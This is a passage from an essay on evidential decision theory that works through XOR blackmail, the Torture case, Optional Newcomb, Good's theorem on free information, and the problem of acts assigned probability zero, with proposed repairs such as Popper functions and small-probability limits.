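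Following the earlier plan can also be expensive. If the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail mistakenly releases the virus against an agent that refuses to pay, the agent loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In their version of the case, an agent following functional decision theory refuses even when it knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, as long as such mistakes are rare enough.

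In XOR blackmail, refusing to pay doesn't involve a sacrifice of this kind, and CDT recommends refusing even after the agent has taken the letter into account. A critic of EDT can therefore object to paying without claiming that the agent should defer to what they would have judged best before the letter arrived.

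## Paying for better news

David Lewis made a similar objection in 1981, long before the XOR blackmail problem existed. He accused EDT of managing the news and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Lewis thought an agent that managed the news was as foolish as the ostrich of the fable, which buries its head in the sand when danger comes and is no safer for it.

He was writing about Newcomb's problem and didn't expect to convert the other side. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) quotes him calling the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

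### Other reasons to take one box

Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but used the wrong case, Newcomb's problem, to show it. Even if taking one box is a mistake, it need not be the mistake of choosing an act for the news it brings, because some theories recommend taking one box without giving any weight to news.

One of them, functional decision theory, treats the prediction as depending on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so the content of the opaque box moves from the upstream factors, K, to the downstream ones, C. The theory then weights what remains in K by Pr(K), as CDT does. Meacham's theory recommends taking one box because that was the best choice to be bound to before the prediction.

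Even a causal agent might take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider that the agent may be a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. For an agent that cares only about the real player's money, a chance of about one in a thousand that it is the simulation is enough to outweigh the $1,000. Price instead proposes that in the most extreme Newcomb problems we should describe causation itself as strange, and take one box on causal grounds.

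A better test of Lewis's charge would be a case where EDT gives plainly bad advice and these other theories don't. XOR blackmail is such a case, but it requires an exotic predictor, so Isaacs and Levinstein devised another, which they call Torture.

### The Torture case

An organization has abducted a man named John. His captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually free him unharmed, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. They keep him in a cell for two rounds before he learns the result.

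In each round a light flashes green or red. After heads it is green 90% of the time, and after tails it is red 90% of the time. If John sees green, he has nothing to decide. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it is sure to flash red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. A payment in round 2 achieves nothing, since there is no round 3, but John can't tell which round he is in. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light. Should he pay?

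If he doesn't pay, he never rigs the device. The red light is then an ordinary signal that is right 90% of the time, and his probability of torture is 0.9.

If he pays, he also pays whenever else he sees red, so there are two possible sequences:

- **Red, then red.** The first light was a real signal and the second was rigged. The probability of torture is 0.9.
- **Green, then red.** Both lights were real signals and they point in opposite directions. The probability of torture is 0.5.

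Unless John is sure that he is in round 1, his probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9, so paying is good news.

The exact figure depends on how likely he thinks each round is. If he thinks the two rounds are equally likely before he sees the light, we can find the figure by counting the red lights that 1,000 captives would see on average.

| | All would pay | None would pay |
|---|---|---|
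| Captives who face torture | 500 | 500 |
| Captives who see red at least once | 590, of whom 495 face torture (83.9%) | 590, of whom 495 face torture (83.9%) |
| Red lights seen | 1,090, of which 945 are seen by captives who face torture (86.7%) | 1,000, of which 900 are seen by captives who face torture (90%) |
| Total paid | $1,090 | $0 |

Rigging the device turns 90 green lights red, and 45 of those appear to captives who will go free. Adding these 90 to the other 1,000 red lights makes a red light slightly weaker evidence of torture. John's probability of torture falls by 3.3 percentage points, so even if he pays twice, EDT recommends paying as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

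Under CDT, he should keep his money, because he can't change how the coin landed. The same is true under functional decision theory, because the coin doesn't depend on his decision procedure. Payers face torture exactly as often as everyone else (first row of the table), so here evidentialists, rather than causalists as usual, have to answer the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection.

John's payment doesn't even change the light he is looking at. Only an earlier payment could have rigged that light, and paying now is merely evidence that he paid before. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to someone with rare but painful migraines. A company can predict the migraines and sends a warning the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend paying the fee, since the number of migraines stays the same. But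 someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that he had paid the fee in the past. In Torture, John pays to get this sort of evidence about his past.

The only prediction in the story is John's prediction of his own behavior. People often know how they would behave in a given situation, and Isaacs and Levinstein say the case still works if John isn't certain. They suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to make the same choice, for readers who regard memory loss as a failure of rationality.

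They also think the case is immune to the tickle defence, because what matters is what John actually chooses, not any feeling that comes before the choice. That is right if he is certain that his choices match, but the defence regains some force if he is less than certain. Suppose he could tell from his motives that he would almost certainly have paid in the other round. He would then learn little about that round from refusing now, and the red light would be about equally worrying whether or not he paid now.

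### What a red light tells John

The argument depends on counting red lights. If we count captives who see red at least once, the probability of torture is 83.9% whether they pay or not, and EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

Some philosophers think that captives are the right thing to count. They accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the *Relevance Limiting Thesis*. According to this thesis, learning about one's own place in the world, such as "this is round 2", shouldn't change one's confidence in claims about what the world is like, such as "the coin landed tails". When John sees red, all he learns about the world is that he sees red at least once. This rules out green–green but doesn't favour red–red over a sequence with a single red light. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the thesis invalidates their original argument.

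They reply first that most philosophers reject the thesis, partly because of cases like this one. Suppose the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. Red flashes are still more common after tails, so seeing one looks like evidence of tails. But John is certain to see both colours at some point, so the thesis implies that no flash tells him anything about the coin.

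Their second reply is a new version of the case that works even if the thesis is true. It borrows Titelbaum's "technicolor" trick of ensuring that no experience occurs twice. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. Suppose John sees a dim red light. No captive sees two of those, so counting captives and counting lights give the same answer. Of 2,000 captives who would pay, 1,090 see a dim red light and 945 of these face torture, which is 86.7%. Of 2,000 who would not pay, 1,000 see one and 900 of these face torture, which is 90%, so EDT again recommends paying.

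Isaacs and Levinstein add, without giving the calculation, that John would rather pay on any red light than only on bright ones or only on dim ones, but this appears to be a mistake. Only an earlier payment on a bright red light can rig a dim one. So when John sees a dim red light, a plan to pay only on bright lights gives him the same 86.7% and saves him a dollar. The new version therefore works only if John is sure that he treats bright and dim lights alike, so that paying on this one is evidence that he paid on the other. This is an extra assumption, though it is easy to believe of most people.

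An evidentialist might also adopt the Relevance Limiting Thesis because it can prevent a sure loss. In the *Sleeping Beauty* puzzle, scientists toss a fair coin on Sunday and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. In a version Briggs published in 2010, they also offer her bets. With convenient numbers, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, so she takes it. Each time she wakes, they offer a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

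Suppose Beauty counts wakings, as John counted lights, and so gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. As an evidential agent, she also reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will accept the bet on both days and win $12. She therefore values the bet at −19/3 + 2/3 × 12, or about +$1.67, and accepts it. Together, the two bets lose her $2 however the coin landed. If she had followed the thesis and kept heads at 1/2, she would have valued the second bet at −$3.50 and refused it.

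*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong post from 2024, argues that this is a bad reason to choose a rule for updating beliefs. What Beauty should believe about the coin surely doesn't depend on which decision theory she follows. The protection is also incomplete, since Conitzer found a similar sure loss for evidential agents who follow a rule of this kind, in a case where the wakings differ in some irrelevant detail. The post favors accepting that EDT manages the news in such cases, as it does in XOR blackmail.

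### Paying not to know

In *Torture*, John pays to make a signal less informative. Evidential agents will also pay to avoid a signal altogether. *Optional Newcomb* uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but the experimenters reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent first pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take.

As in the transparent Newcomb problem, an evidential agent that knows what is in the opaque box takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that lets the experimenters tell it what is in the box can expect $11,000. An agent that isn't told takes only the opaque box and can expect $990,000. The agent therefore pays the $1 not to be told, and would pay up to $979,000. Wells's *Evidence and Rationalization* discusses a version called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the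 opaque box for free. According to EDT, it should take that box without looking.

This conflicts with the common view that free information can't make a decision worse. Wells gives a simple example. One of two boxes contains $100, and you are 75% confident that it is box A. Taking A at once is worth $75 on average, but if you look inside A first, you are sure to get the $100. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind. Let e stand for the possible observations and a for the available acts:

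```
Σ_e Pr(e) · max_a EU(a | e)   ≥   max_a Σ_e Pr(e) · EU(a | e)
```

On the left side, the agent picks the best act after each possible observation, while on the right it picks one act for all of them. The left side is at least as large because the agent can still pick the same act after every observation.

The proof uses the same Pr(e) on both sides of the inequality. For an evidential agent in Optional Newcomb, the probability that the box is full is 1% if it looks and 99% if it takes one box without looking, so the inequality no longer compares the agent's real options. A causal agent uses a single probability and takes both boxes in any case, so it has no reason to pay.

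Refusing free information sounds like exactly what an ostrich would do. But Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's result may fail for reasons unrelated to EDT. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you where the hand is only to within one position on either side. You may buy a bet that it points to an odd number or a bet that it points to an even one, and each costs 60 cents and pays $1. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so you do better not to look. (The example assumes that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is, which is controversial.)

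Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also considers the general claim false. Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing it with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. On this advice, looking is worthwhile only if what you see affects what you do. The evidential agent in Optional Newcomb would take both boxes whatever it saw, so by that standard it has no reason to look.

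Isaacs and Levinstein also find Optional Newcomb less troubling than Torture. The agent's dollar stops its later self from making a choice that the agent now regards as bad. If the agent could commit to taking one box, it wouldn't need to pay. An agent that knew of the blackmail scheme in advance might take similar precautions. In the comments on Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014), an early account of the blackmail case, abramdemski noted that a forewarned agent would send the researcher's e-mails to its spam folder and block her calls. John has no later decision to influence, so his dollar buys only better news.

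### Ahmed on ostriches

In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Ahmed accepts that EDT recommends some acts that signal good news without causing it, and others that scramble their own signals of bad news. He finds both kinds of advice defensible. He also doubts that "ostrich-like" is a useful charge, because every standard decision theory is ostrich-like in some senses of the term, and not even EDT is in others. He prefers to call a theory ostrich-like if it would tell people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes them think everything is fantastic.

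EDT doesn't recommend such pills for the sake of the beliefs they produce. It uses John's probability of torture *given that he takes the pill*, which is still 0.9 even though the pill would make him feel sure of his release. His probability of torture given that he pays the dollar is lower.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed about the pill and don't want to argue over a definition. They maintain that paying in Torture is a mistake whatever we call it, and that EDT makes this mistake by mismanaging the news. An evidentialist can answer that John isn't deceiving himself, because his evidence supports a probability of 86.7% if he pays. But John also knows that half of all captives face torture whether they pay or not, so it's hard to see what he gains by paying.

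## Acts of probability zero

John's reason to pay is that torture is less probable if he pays than if he refuses. But if he is certain that he will refuse, his probability of torture given that he pays does not exist, and EDT has no score for paying. The same gap can open in any problem, because each conditional probability in an evidential score involves dividing by the probability of the act:

```
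Pr(K | A) = Pr(K and A) / Pr(A) = 0 / 0     when Pr(A) = 0
```

The numerator, Pr(K and A), is also zero, since "K and A" can't be more probable than A alone. Dividing it by Pr(A) means finding a number that, multiplied by Pr(A), gives Pr(K and A). When both are zero, every number works. An act of probability zero therefore gets no score, rather than a low one, and the agent can't rank it against the alternatives.

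### How an agent comes to rule out an act

An agent may rule out an act because it has already decided what to do, or because it understands itself very well. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, where the agent's program and inputs determine what it will do. They point out that a sufficiently accurate description of such a world gives every act the agent won't perform a probability of zero. Self-knowledge helped the agent in the smoking lesion problem, but an evidential agent that reasons from such a description can score only the act it will perform, so it can't compare that act with any other.

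The calculation is also circular, because the agent needs probabilities for its acts before it can score them, but once it has the scores, it can work out which act it will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their formula for EDT doesn't explain how an agent could reach consistent beliefs about what the formula will recommend. They suggest that this may require something like Jeffrey's ratification procedure.

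### The exclusion convention

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with missing scores by adopting the convention that their evidential agent doesn't consider acts of probability zero. Otherwise, whenever a score was missing, EDT would not determine which act to choose. But under this convention, an agent that is certain of one act has only that act to choose from, and performs it however bad it is.

The agent therefore does whatever it is certain it will do. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes one box if it is certain it will take one, and both if it is certain it will take both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this observation to Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). An evidential agent will do anything if its beliefs about its own acts are extreme enough, whatever else it knows about the world.

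They also suggest that the tickle defence and ratification can be seen as ways of reducing the probability of one-boxing to zero. That doesn't fit Eells's argument very well, because his agent compares the two acts and finds the hidden cause equally probable given either. The agent can do this only if both acts have nonzero probability.

### The $5 and $10 problem

Suppose an agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It is certain that it will take the $5. Its score for the $5 is 5, its score for the $10 is 0/0, and under the convention it takes the $5. If it had given the $10 a one-in-a-million chance, and expected simply to receive whichever note it took, the $10 would have scored 10 and the agent would have taken it. (Adding a little uncertainty doesn't always work so well, because the reason the agent might take the $10 can affect the score.)

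The agent correctly believes that it will take the $5, and nothing it observes will ever count against that belief. Its bad choice therefore can't be blamed on serious misinformation, which would lead any decision theory to give bad advice.

abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, discuss agents that reason about themselves by logical proof. In the comments, abramdemski starts with someone who knows that she will take the $10. If she tries to imagine taking the $5, she may reach absurd conclusions, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she takes the $10 anyway. An agent that knows it will take the $5 may reach equally absurd conclusions about the $10, and these keep it from choosing the better note. He thinks humans would rarely get into this position, but formal reasoners could do so quite easily.

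One way this could happen involves Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Suppose an agent looks for proofs of how much money it would get from taking each note, then takes the note with the higher proven payoff. Let S be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. If the agent proves S, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because standard logic counts an "if" sentence as true when its first part is false.
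3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this by studying its own program.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5. This sketch assumes that the agent searches long enough and finds this proof before any other. The argument uses no probabilities, but it has a similar fault, because the agent's conclusion about the $10 goes unrefuted only because the agent never takes the $10.

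### Certainty and the blackmail letter

The homeowner's choice depends on her beliefs about herself in the same way. With an infallible predictor, and the letter in her hand, her evidential scores are:

| Her probability of paying | V(pay) | V(refuse) | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undefined | −$1,000,000 | Refuses |
| One in a billion | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pays |
| One half | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pays |
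| 1 | −$1,000 | Undefined | Pays |

In the second row, the probability that she pays and has no termites is one in a billion, and so is the probability that she pays. Dividing one by the other gives 1, the same as if she had been undecided. An owner who is almost sure that she will refuse therefore still pays, and she refuses only if she is completely certain that she will.

This assumes that the prediction tracks her act even when the act is very improbable. Suppose instead that the predictor foresees only her decision, and that she could pay only through a slip that the predictor can't foresee. Then paying is no evidence against termites, so she refuses, as in the test of ratifiability.

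Being certain of refusing is profitable, since refusers lose less on average than payers. But an owner who follows EDT and already has the letter would not choose to become certain. If someone offered her a pill that made her certain of refusing, she would turn it down, because taking it would be evidence that she would refuse and so has termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw on a 2007 complaint by Joyce. If an evidential agent does well only when someone else has worked out the best act and persuaded the agent that it will perform that act, that person has done the job of a theory of rational choice. The same persuasion would work just as well for a terrible act. An owner persuaded that she will pay $900,000 pays it, and the theory provides no objection.

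An evidentialist can answer that a rational agent would never be completely certain of its act before choosing. This removes the arbitrary cases, but if the predictor makes no errors, it also removes the only case in which EDT recommends that the homeowner refuse to pay. A defender who wants EDT to recommend refusal can't rely on excluding acts of probability zero and also dismiss certainty as irrational.

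### Does causal decision theory escape?

CDT weights upstream factors by Pr(K), which doesn't depend on the act. However, its formula also contains the probability of the downstream factors, Pr(C | K, A), and this has the same defect:

```
Pr(C | K, A) = Pr(C and K and A) / Pr(K and A) = 0 / 0     when Pr(A) = 0
```

If the agent is certain to take the $5, this formula can't even be used to show that the agent would have $10 after taking the $10. CDT avoids the problem only if it gets its probabilities without using this formula.

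One way to evaluate an act of probability zero is to use interventions. A causal graph has a table for each variable, listing its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The table for "money received" can include a row for taking the $10 even if the agent never takes it. To evaluate do(take $10), the agent sets the act and reads off that row, without dividing by the probability of the act. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could in principle find these probabilities by experiment, assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording what happens. Predictors must not be able to foresee the assignments, or the assignments would affect their forecasts too.

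Another way is to write the causal score with counterfactuals, as Joyce (2009) does in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*.

```
U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)
```

Here each K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, so it already specifies what would happen if the agent took the $10. The formula contains no probability conditional on the act. With either method, a causal agent that starts certain that it will take the $5 takes the $10 instead.

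An evidential agent could also take the missing conditional probability from a source other than its own beliefs. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities of the person choosing in Newcomb's problem from those of an outside observer with records of past predictions. An observer who has watched thousands of one-boxers knows how often they found the million. A person certain of taking both boxes could adopt that figure for one-boxing, but it would not be a ratio of her own probabilities.

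Conditioning on the output of a decision procedure leads to a similar difficulty. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so the claim that it outputs anything else is logically false. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal definition of probabilities conditional on such claims, which is why their functional decision theory intervenes on the output instead.

### Should an agent predict its own choice?

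Some philosophers object to assigning probabilities to one's own acts while deciding what to do, as all these calculations do. Spohn argues that such probabilities play no part in a decision, because the agent will choose the act it likes most, given what it expects each act to lead to, however probable that act was. He adds that we normally measure a person's probabilities by the odds at which she will bet. But she can make sure that she wins a bet on her own act, so her willingness to take it depends only on whether the winnings make the act worth doing, not on the odds.

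Spohn therefore rejects Jeffrey's model, in which acts have probabilities like any other event. He prefers one by Peter Fishburn that gives each act its own set of probabilities for the consequences, so that nobody has to divide by the probability of the act. But he also notes that the ban spreads to other events. Suppose an event B has different probabilities given an act A and given its alternative. Then:

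```
Pr(A) = [ Pr(B) − Pr(B | not-A) ] / [ Pr(B | A) − Pr(B | not-A) ]
```

Anyone who has a probability for B can use this equation to find one for A. For the homeowner with the letter, let A be that she refuses to pay and B that she has termites. Termites are certain if she refuses and impossible if she pays, so Pr(refuse) equals Pr(termites). If she is not allowed to assign a probability to refusing before she decides, she is not allowed to assign one to termites before then either.

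In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek finds such consequences implausible. A person choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, would have to give up any view on how likely she is to worry. His probabilities would vanish when he started to deliberate and reappear when he finished, even though he had learned nothing. Hájek responds to the argument from betting by observing that a bet can change the confidence it is supposed to measure. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident with a million dollars riding on it.

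Isaac Levi argues that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its options if principles of rational choice are to be useful. Suppose an agent does assign them and is certain that it will choose rationally. Levi holds that it must then rule out every irrational option, giving each probability zero, and that an agent can choose only among options it hasn't ruled out. Only rational options would remain, so a principle of rational choice would have nothing to reject.

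Hájek replies that a rational agent needn't be certain of its own rationality. Even if it is, it may still have to work out which option is rational. Someone who is certain that she will choose the red wine is also still able to choose the white. This last reply also counts against the exclusion convention, since the agent that is certain that it will leave the $10 note can still take it.

Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* discusses Wlodek Rabinowicz's distinction between two theses. The strong thesis is that a deliberating agent assigns no probabilities to its options, and the weak thesis is that it never assigns them a probability of zero or one. The weak thesis would be enough to protect EDT, because every evidential score would then be defined. Under the strong thesis, Jeffrey's ratio is undefined for every option because it has no denominator. Levi thinks the weak thesis,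 as Rabinowicz states it, is false.

Stern's *The Chances of Choices* explores a different restriction, on objective chances. Under this restriction, a choice is genuinely the agent's own only if every option has the same chance just before the choice is made. If the agent's confidence matched those chances, no option in such a choice would have probability zero. But the restriction conflicts with the fact that people often come to a choice already inclined one way, and Stern does not conclude that we should accept it.

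CDT may need probabilities for acts too. Joyce discusses Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, in which you can shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. Some people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and makes them miss. If you think there is a 30% chance that you have it, shooting has a causal score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion. If you became certain that you would shoot, and so raised your probability of having the lesion to 75%, the score would fall to −5.

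So the score depends on how likely you think you are to shoot. Joyce holds that you should act only once you have taken this information into account. In his model, you revise your probabilities until further reflection changes nothing. Here, that happens when you give the lesion a 50% chance and both acts score zero. He also requires that these revisions never cut an act's probability to zero merely because it currently looks worse, since that would remove it from later consideration. One of his example rules multiplies each act's probability by a number at every step, so an act that starts at zero stays at zero. A causal agent can still score such an act, but under that rule it can't become more inclined to perform it.

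Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of this dispute is about words. They compare a deliberating agent to Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it and is now walking in the garden, thinking over new evidence. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she hasn't settled on another figure. The gap is harmless, like the one on an airport arrivals board while its flaps are turning. They argue that to deliberate is to update one's beliefs about what one will do, so deliberation leaves the same kind of gap. We could still call Marple's earlier figure her probability, as long as we remember that it is under review.

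This makes Hájek's vanishing probabilities easier to understand, but it doesn't supply the probabilities that EDT requires. An agent who is merely reviewing an earlier probability for an act can use it provisionally in Jeffrey's formula, but an agent who has no probability for the act must get the formula's conditional probabilities from another source.

### Problems with no consistent description

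The agent that is certain to take the $5 has consistent beliefs, even though one of its acts has probability zero and so has no score. Some stories about predictors, however, are contradictory when applied to certain agents.

MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of the transparent Newcomb problem in which a highly accurate predictor puts the million in the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box. The prediction is about what the agent will actually do, not what it would do if it saw a full box. Suppose the agent's rule is to take one box only if the million is missing.

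| Second box | What the agent takes | What a correct forecast would have led to |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both boxes | Empty box |
| Empty | One box | Full box |

The forecast is wrong in both cases, so the predictor can't be accurate about this agent. Switching from EDT to CDT doesn't help, because no set of probabilities fits the story. Meacham's solution was to forbid agents from following such rules.

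MacDermott and colleagues instead change what the predictor forecasts. In a causal graph of the original story, the prediction depends on the decision, and the decision depends on the prediction because the agent sees the box. These arrows form a loop, which such graphs don't allow. A *mechanised* causal graph gives each variable a further variable for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. For a decision, this is the decision-rule variable from their account of updateless choice, and the prediction can depend on that instead:

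```
contradictory:   decision → prediction → decision

consistent:      decision rule → prediction → decision
                 decision rule → decision
```

The predictor now forecasts what the agent would do if it saw that the second box was full. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the forecast about the full box was still correct.

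The wording of the blackmail letter matters for the same reason. Suppose the predictor sent the letter if and only if exactly one of the claims "you will pay" and "you have termites" was true, where the first claim doesn't mention the letter. Suppose also that the owner has termites and would pay only if she received the letter. If it came, she would pay and both claims would be true, so the predictor shouldn't have sent it. If it didn't come, she wouldn't pay and only one claim would be true, so the predictor should have sent it. The usual version avoids this contradiction because its claim is about what she would do *on receiving the letter*, which is part of her decision rule.

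Making the prediction depend on the rule removes the contradiction, but some scores can still be undefined. An evidential agent that ranks decision rules instead of acts still divides by the probability of each rule. If it is certain which rule it follows, the others have probability zero and so have no score.

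## Repairs for the undefined value

An evidential agent cannot score an act to which it assigns probability zero, because calculating the score requires dividing by that probability. One repair is to stop defining conditional probability by division, and the others keep the division but give every act a small positive probability. Each repair lets an agent in the $5 and $10 problem put a value on the note it was certain it would not take, but in XOR blackmail these repairs can lead an agent either to pay or to refuse.

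### Conditional probability as the starting point

In the usual theory, events have probabilities, and conditional probabilities are ratios of these. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi treated conditional probability as basic instead, an idea that *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* traces back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) lists the axioms for a *Popper function*, which gives a number P(B | A) for each pair of events. The most important axiom here is a rule for multiplying:

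```
P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | A and C)
```

The ordinary probability of A is its probability given something that must be true. If this is above zero, the rule yields the usual ratio for P(B | A). If it is zero, P(B | A) still has a value, but the rule reduces to 0 = 0 × P(B | A), which any value satisfies.

Sometimes the right value is obvious. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, considers a point chosen at random on a globe. The probability that it lies exactly on a given line of longitude is zero, because there are infinitely many such lines. But if it does lie on that line, there is surely a 50% chance that it is in the northern hemisphere. This answer follows from the symmetry of the globe, but there is usually no such symmetry to rely on when the condition is an act that an agent has ruled out.

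The agent's other probabilities don't determine the value either. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, points out that using one Popper function for conditions with positive probability and another for conditions with probability zero still yields a Popper function.

If a homeowner has the blackmail letter and is certain that she will refuse to pay, she is also certain that she has termites, because the predictor never errs. At least two Popper functions fit these beliefs.

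- **If she pays, the predictor was right about that too.** The probability of termites given that she pays is zero. Paying scores −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying.
- **If she pays, she still has termites.** Paying scores −$1,001,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so EDT recommends refusing.

In the second case, the predictor would have made a mistake. Her certainty that it never errs doesn't exclude this, because a claim with probability one can still be false given an event with probability zero.

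One could insist that the predictor is right on every supposition, however improbable, but the agent's ordinary probabilities don't contain that information. In a comment on abramdemski's (2017) post *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested taking conditional probability as basic. The reply was that this helps somewhat but requires already knowing enough about the structure of the situation to get good answers.

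### Limits of small probabilities

Popper functions are closely tied to theories that allow infinitely small probabilities, according to *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016). So an agent could give a ruled-out act an infinitely small probability. It could also give the act a small ordinary probability, ε, and find the limit of the act's score as ε goes to zero. Either way, the agent must decide how to divide that probability among the possible states.

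*Two Notions of Best Response*, a forum post, leaves this open. It counts an act as an evidential best response if *some* infinitely small adjustment makes every act possible and gives no other act a higher score. Refusing is therefore a best response for an owner who is certain to refuse, because the adjustment can place all her rare payments in houses with termites. Paying is also a best response for an owner who is certain to pay, because the adjustment can place all her rare refusals in such houses.

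The same difficulty affects *dependency equilibria*, which Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 2003 to explain how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a dependency equilibrium, each player maximises expected payoff conditional on the chosen strategy, so one player's choice can be evidence about another's. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that the definition needs a limit because the denominators of these conditional payoffs may be zero.

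For example, suppose two prisoners each get 2 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both are almost certain to stay silent. If their rare confessions always happen together, a prisoner gets 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent, so silence is best. If the confessions are independent, he gets 3 by confessing, so confessing is best. The definition requires only one suitable sequence of probabilities, so mutual silence qualifies. Mutual confession also qualifies, because a prisoner whose rare silence is independent of the other's choice gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by confessing.

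*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) generalises a theorem of Spohn's. If a combination of strategies leaves some players better off than a Nash equilibrium does, and nobody worse off, it is a dependency equilibrium. The equilibrium condition therefore does little to narrow down what players should believe about each other. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for cases where the denominator is zero. Such changes affect which outcomes qualify. For example, *Elliptic curves in game theory* mentions a stricter definition that excludes some Nash equilibria.

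### Random slips and the blackmail letter

Suppose the homeowner does what she decides, except for rare random slips. As in the test of ratifiability, EDT then supports paying if the predictor foresees the slips, and refusing if it foresees only her decision.

A predictor might also foresee some slips and miss others. Let t be the probability of termites, ε the probability of a slip, and f the share of slips that the predictor foresees. Assume that slips are unrelated to termites. If the owner has decided to refuse, she can receive the letter and pay in two ways:

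```
foreseen slip, no termites:     ε · f · (1 − t)

unforeseen slip, termites:      ε · (1 − f) · t

P(termites | pay, letter)  =  (1 − f)t / [ (1 − f)t + f(1 − t) ]
```

The ε cancels, so making slips rarer doesn't change her score for paying. That score depends on the share of slips that the predictor foresees. With termites in 1% of houses, the scores are as follows.

| Slips foreseen | Score for paying, if she has decided to refuse | Score for refusing, if she has decided to pay | Decision that EDT supports |
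|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1,001,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 1% | −$501,000 | −$102 | Neither |
| 50% | −$11,000 | −$10,000 | Pay |
| All | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |

If the owner has decided to refuse, her score for refusing is −$1,000,000, and she compares it with the second column. If she has decided to pay, her score for paying is −$1,000, and she compares it with the third column.

Someone who intends to refuse starts to prefer paying once the predictor foresees about one in 99,000 of her slips. Such a small share is enough because a foreseen slip brings a letter to the 99% of houses without termites, while an unforeseen slip brings one only to the 1% with termites. Someone who intends to pay prefers refusing until the predictor foresees about 9% of her slips. Between these two figures, whichever act she decides on, the other scores higher, as in Death in Damascus.

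### The cause of a rare act

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a suboptimal act and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged, and would pay a significant sum to be reset. EDT might therefore rank the suboptimal act higher, even though taking the best act wouldn't cause the damage.

To put numbers on this, suppose the acts are taking a $5 note and taking a $10 note, and that damage costs the agent $20. Let r be the probability that a cosmic ray makes it take the $10, and h the probability that it takes the $10 for some harmless reason, such as hesitation. Then:

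```
V($5)  = 5

V($10) = 10 − 20 · r / (r + h)
```

If cosmic rays are the only possible cause, the $10 scores −10 however rare they are. The agent prefers the $10 only if harmless causes are more than three times as common as cosmic rays. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so both can be as small as we like.

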